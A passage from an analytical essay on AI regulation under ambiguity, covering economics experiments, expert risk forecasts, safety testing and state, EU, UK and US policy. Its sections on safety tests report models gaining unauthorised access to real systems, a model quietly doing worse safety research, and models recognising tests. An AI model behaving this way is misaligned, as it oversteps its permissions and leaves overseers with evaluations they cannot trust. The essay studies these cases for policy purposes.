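| Mild ambiguity | 21 | 5% or 10% | Between 20% and 80% | €13.83 |
| Full ambiguity | 19 | 5% or 10% | Not given | €15.14 |

In each group, the opportunity vanished before the student acted in 40 to 54 percent of rounds, and the averages correct for this. Greater risk made people wait longer, as the theory of option value predicts. Full ambiguity also made them wait three or four seconds longer, which contradicts the maxmin rule. A maxmin investor should act sooner here, because the payoff from investing is known and only the danger of waiting is ambiguous. In the model, an investor with moderate risk aversion invests at just under €14 when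 the odds are known and at €12.20 under full ambiguity. Mild ambiguity had no clear effect on how long people waited.

Della Seta and colleagues suggest that people with vague starting beliefs give new evidence too much weight. The opportunity's survival is good news, so they become too confident and keep waiting. Optimism alone is an unlikely explanation, because by the model's formulas, someone with the same risk aversion would wait until €15.14 only if they were more than 80 percent sure of the slow rate from the start. There is also some independent evidence that people overweight new information under ambiguity. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, describes an experiment by Moreno and Rosokha (2016) in which people did so for an ambiguous urn but not for one whose contents came from a known lottery. A regulator with the same habit would read too much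 into each month without an AI disaster.

The design may also have weakened any dislike of ambiguity, because each student saw only one version of the game. Fox and Tversky had found that people place a lower value on ambiguous bets mainly when they can compare them with bets whose odds are known.

### Executives who acted sooner

Izhakian and Yermack found the opposite in data on company executives. Ambiguity led them to exercise stock options sooner, while volatility led them to wait. The study covered 63,244 exercises by 19,192 employees of 3,006 firms from 1996 to 2013, and treated ambiguity as the variance of the probabilities of gains and losses. The effect of volatility was about 2.5 times as strong as that of ambiguity.

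The executives have far more at stake than the laboratory subjects, and they know their firms. But the researchers could not observe which probabilities an executive had in mind, so they had to infer ambiguity from market data. High measured ambiguity may also coincide with something else that makes people sell, such as trouble at the firm. Della Seta and colleagues controlled what their subjects knew, so their result is cleaner evidence about cause, though it rests on two groups of fewer than 20 students. Together, the two studies do not settle the direction of the effect, even in the case where theory is clearest.

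### What people pay to remove ambiguity

In 2010 the economist Arthur Snow proved that people who dislike ambiguity will pay for information that reduces it, even if their average expectations stay the same. In Bricet's summary, information that resolves ambiguity completely is worth more when there is more ambiguity and when the person is more averse to it. This seems to contradict the urn model, in which the option to learn loses value as ambiguity grows.

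The two results concern different kinds of evidence. The table gives the value of learning in the urn model when the tilt is ¼ and slow evidence costs 0.001 per unit of time.

| Evidence | Known urn available | No ambiguity (ε = 0) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and decisive | No | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| Immediate and decisive | Yes | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Slow and noisy | No | 0.210 | 0.311 | 0.272 |
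| Slow and noisy | Yes | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.047 |

The first row matches Snow's prediction. Without the known urn, a decisive test raises the worst-case payoff from ½ − εα to ½ + α, so it is worth α(1 + ε), which grows with ambiguity. The value of learning falls steadily as ambiguity grows only in the last row, where the evidence is slow and the known urn is available as an alternative.

Snow also defines greater ambiguity differently from Epstein and Ji, as a wider spread of possible probabilities around the same average. In the urn model, this corresponds to a larger tilt, α, which makes even slow learning more attractive. Epstein and Ji instead hold the tilt fixed and widen the range of credible odds about its direction.

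Few experiments test Snow's prediction directly. Attanasi and Montesano (2012), in *The price for information about probabilities and its relation with risk*, propose measuring ambiguity aversion by the highest price a person would pay to learn the probability of an event. They distinguish buyers who must then play the lottery from those who may walk away. Their contribution is theoretical, though they include instructions for running the experiment. Six years later, Bricet wrote that there was still no evidence on how ambiguity attitudes affect what people pay for information, and proposed another design, with samples of five different sizes.

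The nearest results come from two other studies. One of Trautmann and Zeckhauser's tasks had no bag with known contents. Forty-three students could bet on a bag of four marbles for €20 without evidence, or for a smaller prize after seeing one marble. Seeing a marble raises the chance of winning from 50 to 61.7 percent, so a prize of €16.20 makes the two bets equally good. On average, the students would accept a prize as low as €14.08, so they were willing to give up €5.92 of the prize for evidence worth €3.80.

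People who neglected evidence when a known bag was available thus overpaid for it when there was no known bag, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Confusion explains it at least as well. Fifteen students overpaid for information by accepting prizes below €14, and 8 of them planned to misuse it by ignoring the marble's colour or betting against it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser also warn that the pricing procedure is hard to understand.

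In *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) gave people six problems with two options each. They undervalued trying an option but overpaid to be told its true average, as ambiguity aversion implies. However, their errors changed only with the number of rounds left to play, when they should also have varied with small changes in the spread of possible averages. Anderson concludes that ambiguity aversion is a likely cause, along with mental shortcuts for a difficult calculation.

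Another experiment that Bricet reviews, by Ambuehl and Li, found that people strongly prefer information that settles a question completely and respond too little to improvements in partial information. This matches the choices of the students who wanted the decisive draw but not the four-chip bag. A government whose officials think the same way might readily pay for a test expected to give a clear verdict and underfund the incident records that would slowly narrow the range.

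### Paying not to know

Partial information can also increase ambiguity. In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) showed 115 people in Heidelberg an urn with 21 balls. Five were green with the number 1, five were blue with the number 2, and the other eleven were either green with a 3 or blue with a 4, in an unknown mixture. A bet on "3 or 4" paid €10 if it won and €4 if it lost. Its chance of winning was 11 in 21, or 52 percent, whatever the mixture.

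Suppose a person learns before betting that the ball is green. The bet now wins only if the number is 3, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 69 percent. The opposite bet, on "1 or 2", has a 31 to 100 percent chance of winning. The information about the colour is true and relevant, but it replaces known odds with ambiguous ones.

Subjects chose one bet without knowing the colour and one after learning it, then decided which of the two to keep. The informed bet paid €0.50 more whether it won or lost, but 71 of the 115 subjects kept the uninformed one. A maxmin person who could not rule out any mixture would also keep the uninformed bet, because its worst-case value is €7.14, compared with €6.38 for the informed bet, including the bonus.

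In separate choices, 39 subjects showed ambiguity aversion, and 30 of them (77 percent) gave up the €0.50. So did 41 of the other 76 (54 percent). The gap supports a link with ambiguity aversion, but the high share among the other subjects suggests that other motives mattered too. Pasichnichenko and Kops report in the later journal version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, that neither a dislike of complexity nor doubts about the information's reliability can reproduce the results.

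A regulator could be in this position if a broad licensing rule works fairly well against a system's dangers taken together. A test that narrowed the danger to one poorly understood type would make the rule's benefits harder to predict. The regulator should still want the test if the result could lead it to a better rule.

The Heidelberg experiment also provides evidence on Epstein and Ji's assumption that people carry out consistent plans. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects, 51 percent preferred one bet before learning the colour and the opposite bet afterwards, compared with 28 percent of the other subjects. This suggests that Auster and colleagues' model, in which a person's earlier and later selves conflict, describes behaviour better. The difference between the groups was less certain once the researchers excluded people with very weak preferences.

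### Evidence from officials

Students may not make the same choices as policymakers. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) gave participants in the 2015 Paris climate conference Ellsberg-style choices and found that they were generally averse to ambiguity. So experience with an uncertain policy problem does not remove this aversion. But the choices were about bets, and someone who dislikes ambiguous bets could favor either early or late regulation.

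*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments on officials' demand for evidence, covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

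These officials responded to the quality of the evidence much better than the Tilburg students did. But they were buying finished research about a cheap, easily reversible measure, so they did not have to leave a possible danger in place while waiting for a study. The experiments also did not vary how ambiguous the odds were.

### An experiment on AI rules

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to vary ambiguity while people choose between adopting an AI rule and waiting for evidence. Existing experiments leave out much of that decision. The stakes are a few euros, except in the data on executives, and subjects decide alone, whereas an agency has lawyers, ministers and a budget. The vanishing opportunity in Della Seta and colleagues' experiment resembles lock-in, but the student loses only a possible gain and nobody else is harmed.

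Students in these experiments also don't have to explain their mistakes in public. Trautmann and Zeckhauser note that people who act for others, such as doctors and financial advisers, may give extra weight to bad outcomes because they expect blame. Fear of blame could push a regulator toward waiting or toward acting, depending on whether the public blames it more for a needless rule or for a disaster.

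A better study could give officials the two-period AI example, with its free test and its risk of lock-in. One group would know that the chance of danger is 40 percent and that the rule costs 60. A second would know only that the chance is between 20 and 60 percent. A third would know the chance of danger but would know only that the rule costs between 20 and 100. The table shows the best choice in each case for someone who uses maxmin.

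| What the officials know | 40% chance of lock-in | 80% chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Both the danger and the cost | Wait for the test | Adopt the rule now |
| The cost, but only a range for the danger | Adopt the rule now | Adopt the rule now |
| The danger, but only a range for the cost | Wait for the test | Wait for the test |

If ambiguity itself makes officials postpone rules, the second group should wait more often than the first when the chance of lock-in is 40 percent. Under the maxmin rule, the second group should wait less often. To detect a difference of 15 percentage points reliably, the study would need about 170 people in each group, several times as many as in the bag experiments.

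The researchers should record whether officials wait separately from how much they would pay for the test, because an official can postpone a rule without buying any evidence. Other groups could face a slow, noisy test instead of a decisive one, decide in committees, or defend their choice before a panel that knows how it turned out. The panel condition would begin to measure the political consequences of error.

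## Surveys and safety tests: how uncertain AI risk is and how much new evidence settles

In that experiment, the researchers would give officials a range of odds, but a real regulator has to assemble one from published estimates, which vary much more widely than the example's 20 to 60 percent.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 AI experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting political and economic events.

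In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall medians and the median forecast of four leading AI models, made in September on a similar question.

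| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The question they were answering is very unusual, because such a catastrophe would have no precedent. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to unusual ones.

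Median estimates hide the extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its experts' figures with that of Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is sceptical of reducing so many considerations to one number, and quotes an Anthropic safety researcher whose own estimate is above 10 percent. At the other end, the median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million, though the highest estimate from a superforecaster was one in ten.

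Some of the spread comes from definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That definition helps explain why the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, more than thirty times LEAP's 0.3 percent.

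LEAP also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance by 2031, which is much closer to the MIT figures but still not equivalent, because 18 independent risks of 10 percent each would imply an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

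Some LEAP forecasters gave low estimates because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates therefore describe the risk with those rules in place. A regulator who is deciding whether to postpone a rule and treats these estimates as the risk without one will underestimate that risk. The MIT experts assumed that current trends would continue, so their estimates are closer to what a regulator needs to know.

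### Disagreement between people and ambiguity in one person

If one expert is sure that the risk is 1 percent and another is sure that it is 20 percent, they disagree, but neither faces any ambiguity. The regulator faces ambiguity because it can't tell which expert is more credible and has to keep both figures in the set of priors. All the experts might also agree that nobody can rule out any figure between 1 and 20 percent. If each then reported a single best guess, a survey might show hardly any disagreement.

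Bazir reports that disagreement between experts accounts for 51 percent of the variance in LEAP's forecasts of AI's trajectory. The other 49 percent reflects the spread of outcomes within each expert's own forecast. That spread is risk rather than ambiguity, because the expert gives each outcome a probability. To measure ambiguity, a survey would have to ask each person for the lowest and highest probabilities they could not rule out.

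*Expert Opinion*, a review of AI risk surveys, reports that average answers to similar questions about an AI catastrophe ranged from 9 to 19.4 percent in a survey of AI researchers, depending on the wording. This variation suggests that the researchers did not hold firm probabilities, though the questions may have differed slightly in meaning.

Debate has done little to narrow the range of estimates. In the 2022 tournament, 169 participants exchanged evidence for four months and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. *Expert Opinion* describes this sixfold gap as stable throughout the tournament.

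The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and argument. The worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

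Those groups were small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such disagreement is more widespread, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

Bayes' rule helps explain why. If two people agree on what a piece of evidence means, it multiplies their odds by the same factor. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 percent is odds of about 1 to 830. These odds differ by a factor of about 208, and they still will after both people read the same test report.

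The sceptics and the worried group could still come to agree about what to do. Suppose a rule costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent, as in the earlier lock-in table. It is then worth adopting when the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. The sceptics would accept the rule after seeing evidence more than 8 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is harmless. The worried group would drop it only after seeing evidence about 25 times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous.

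### Forecasters expected too little progress

One way to narrow the set of priors is to give less weight to people whose forecasts have failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including some of Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
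| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

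Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 percent.

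These forecasts concern what AI can do and how much people use it, so they do not show who is right about catastrophe. They are indirectly relevant because the experts' estimates of catastrophe depend on the speed of progress. A regulator who concludes that AI is on the rapid path should move from the experts' overall estimate of 2 percent by 2050 towards 5 percent. The record is also a reason to discount the superforecasters' very low numbers from 2022. That reason is weaker now than it would have been then, because in 2026 the median superforecaster thought the smaller harm event more likely than the median expert did, at 70 percent against 62.

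All of this reduces the ambiguity about speed but leaves most of the ambiguity about how dangerous a very capable system would be. Governments hope to learn that from safety tests.

### Three questions for a safety test

A test can assess whether a model is able to cause serious harm, whether it would, or whether its safeguards would stop the harm. Evidence on some of these questions arrives much faster than on others.

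| Question | A quick answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | One success at a dangerous task shows that it can | Whether a failure reflects inability, weak testing or concealment |
| Would the model do it? | Clear harmful behaviour shows that it sometimes would | Whether good behaviour in tests continues elsewhere |
| Do the safeguards hold? | One successful attack shows that they can fail | Whether a stronger model or a more patient attacker would get through |

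Tests settle the question about ability fastest, as the cyber tests of 2026 did when models broke into simulated networks. But measurement is falling behind even here. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reached a similar view in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

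It is much harder to establish whether a model would do harm. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which Anthropic disclosed in July. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

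The fourth incident was therefore in the company's own records for about seven months before it became known. Even then, people could read such incidents in two ways. A model that attacks what it believes to be a simulation may only be following instructions, or it may have ignored signs that the target was real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the error in the setup was the better explanation, and later retreated from that letter.

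A tested model can also distort the evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

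Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence to argue that severe misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed across a model's behaviour. It draws on four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained these models, and direct tests. Taken separately, two of these arguments support a rating of "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

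Combining four moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they can fail separately, but much less so if one flaw could undermine several of them. One possible flaw of this kind, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### What METR's reviews could confirm

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected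 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

So the reviewers agreed with the conclusion because of the first question, and were unpersuaded by much of the evidence on the other two. Reassurance based on a model's lack of capability doesn't last, because regulators can infer little from it about the model's successor, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon more capable successors arrive.

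The review has limits as evidence. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Reviews of another danger, that AI might take over AI research and make progress too fast to control, show how such judgments shift. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is of limited use to a regulator waiting for it if, almost four months later, outsiders can confirm it only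 as plausible.

### Would more money and access fix the tests?

Supporters of waiting can reply that safety testing is young and underfunded, and that today's tests give little indication of what a serious public programme could learn. This reply has some merit. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing material for an outside evaluator. In October it gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month and secret test sets that developers cannot train on, and governments could pay for both.

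The first results of closer access are mixed. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but other experts and legislators cannot check them against that evidence.

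Money and access therefore help most where the method is already known, as with measuring abilities or searching transcripts. They help less when nobody knows which observation would distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it recognises the test. Research may find such an observation, but a regulator can't predict when.

### How much delay the evidence can justify

Random error and distortion affect the value of waiting differently, because distortion may not average out. In Epstein and Ji's model, random error makes study slower but averages out in the end.

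Suppose the highest plausible probability that a system is dangerous is 20 percent, and harmless systems always pass a safety test. If a dangerous system has a 50 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, five passes in a row reduce that probability to 0.8 percent. If instead half of all dangerous systems recognise every test and always pass, while the other half always fail, the first pass reduces the probability to 11 percent and further passes don't change it.

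Under the earlier lock-in condition, studying the risk first helps only if it can spare society an unnecessary rule. If the rule is worth adopting above 1 percent, a test result that leaves the probability at 11 percent cannot do that. The regulator would adopt the rule after either result, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Better tests might reduce the share of dangerous systems that escape detection from a half to a tenth, which would lower the probability after a pass to 2.4 percent. That still would not change the decision, because the share would have to fall below about 4 percent to bring the probability under 1 percent.

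Waiting is easier to justify when the rule is expensive. If the rule is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5 percent, a test that misses a tenth of dangerous systems is good enough. The same tests are useful to a sceptical regulator who would otherwise leave the system unregulated, because a failed test could change that decision. Current safety tests are better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe, so they are more useful to a regulator who starts out unconcerned than to one who starts out worried.

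Evidence is worth less the longer it takes to arrive, even when nothing distorts it. In the earlier example, the rule costs 10, the harm is 1,000 and the probability of danger is 20 percent. If a decisive result could arrive in any month, waiting a month saves an average of 8 multiplied by the chance that the result arrives, and loses an average of 198 multiplied by the chance that harm locks in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the result is at least about 25 times as likely to arrive as lock-in, before counting the cost of the tests. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1 percent a month, the result has to arrive within about 40 months on average, and if the chance is 1 percent, within about four.

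Tests can measure a model's abilities within a four-month deadline, but evidence about whether it would do harm has so far not arrived in time. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They suggest that governments choose triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI systems completing several weeks of software work on their own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. These triggers depend on what AI can do, which tests can measure faster than whether it would do harm. METR's uncertainty about the July models suggests that people may dispute even these triggers, so a law that uses them would have to specify who decides whether a model has met one, and which rule applies until they decide.

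## Observation: which AI rules governments postponed and what information they bought

Since 2024, several governments have dropped, weakened or delayed binding AI rules while setting up new sources of evidence. California is the best place to study the reasoning because its governor vetoed a bill, explained why in writing, commissioned a study, and signed a milder law exactly a year after the veto.

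### California's veto

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off any model under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

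Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, records that the state Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then amended it heavily on industry advice, removing a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly, so the governor's decision was likely to stand. Several technology companies, Nancy Pelosi, and the mayor of San Francisco still opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill*.

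In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any rule to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

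These doubts are mostly about the rule, not the danger. In Miao and Wang's model, ambiguity about the results of acting is a reason to wait, and someone who waits for that reason should find out which rules work. Newsom did roughly that. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on guardrails, starting with an analysis of frontier models. The veto message also cites studies by state agencies of AI threats to critical infrastructure. It doesn't set a date for a new decision or identify a finding that would have persuaded Newsom to sign a bill like SB 1047.

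Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that the veto meant companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from any US policymaker. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

### What the study led to

The experts, led by Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, companies report incidents, outsiders evaluate models, and whistleblowers receive protection. It took no position on any particular bill and did not estimate the odds of a catastrophe. It therefore helped with choosing a rule but did little to narrow the range of credible odds.

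Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it the first US law on frontier AI and describes its approach as "trust but verify". Developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents to the state. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. SB 53 omits the shutdown duty and the liability for catastrophic harm that were in SB 1047.

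SB 53 is a reason not to take Newsom's veto message at face value. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, yet a year later he accepted a similar size threshold in SB 53. That law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Newsom could reasonably have argued that a threshold covering the wrong models does much less harm when it requires companies to publish a document than when it imposes liability and a shutdown duty. But companies also have less reason to fight a less demanding rule, and Anthropic supported SB 53. The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is therefore consistent both with Newsom having learned something and with his having found a compromise with industry.

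*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of SB 53's first year, treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Over that year, hypothetical risks became documented ones as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This is weak evidence that the law itself worked, because some developers published safety findings before it required them to. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which implies that the government still gets little evidence.

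From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to summarise the incident reports each year, and the Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. This will give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the law, but they did not specify what kind of incident, or how many, would justify a stricter duty.

### New York and Illinois

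New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment removed the ban. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the two laws now have largely the same scope, which eased concerns that developers would have to comply with differing state rules.

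New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York therefore gave up a precautionary rule and gained somewhat faster information. But Hochul removed the ban rather than postponing it until the evidence improved, and the main argument for removing it was consistency between states, which has little to do with the odds of harm.

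Illinois went further in July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that the state's law is the only one in the United States to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. KPMG says large developers must commission these audits every year. An audit is still an information measure because it does not stop a release, but the state no longer has to rely on what a company chooses to write about itself.

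The three laws move from disclosure towards verification, as one would expect if legislators were learning that disclosure was not enough. But each law came from a different state, so the sequence may only reflect differences between their legislatures.

### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until technical standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament agreed to use those two dates and drop the link to standards.

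This delay has a deadline, and its original version also had a trigger, the completion of standards that tell companies how to comply. Nobody proposed to shorten or extend the delay based on what researchers learned about harm.

The Commission also left in place the duties that deal with the most ambiguous dangers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale accidents and loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU postponed the rules on hiring software instead, even though far more is known about bias in that software than about loss of control. If ambiguity about harm were the main cause of delay, the EU should have postponed the systemic-risk duties first.

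Britain comes closest to postponing a rule while paying for information. In 2023 its government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before and after release. The institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial commitment of £100 million. In 2024 a new Labour government promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither reported reason involved waiting for the institute's findings.

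### Washington's tests and the White House accord

The US federal government has been more openly hostile to binding rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

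The federal government then tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself override them. A White House framework that would override them had not become law as of July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies.

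Meanwhile, the government gathered information, mostly by asking developers for it. Developers already worked with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI considers this partnership one of the building blocks of a future federal framework. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order also directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models.

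The value of this evidence depends partly on who can use it. The government drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing models under the order but kept it confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI developers are unhappy. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. If the results stay secret too, officials may learn from them, but outside experts can't check them and most legislators can't use them to argue for or against a rule.

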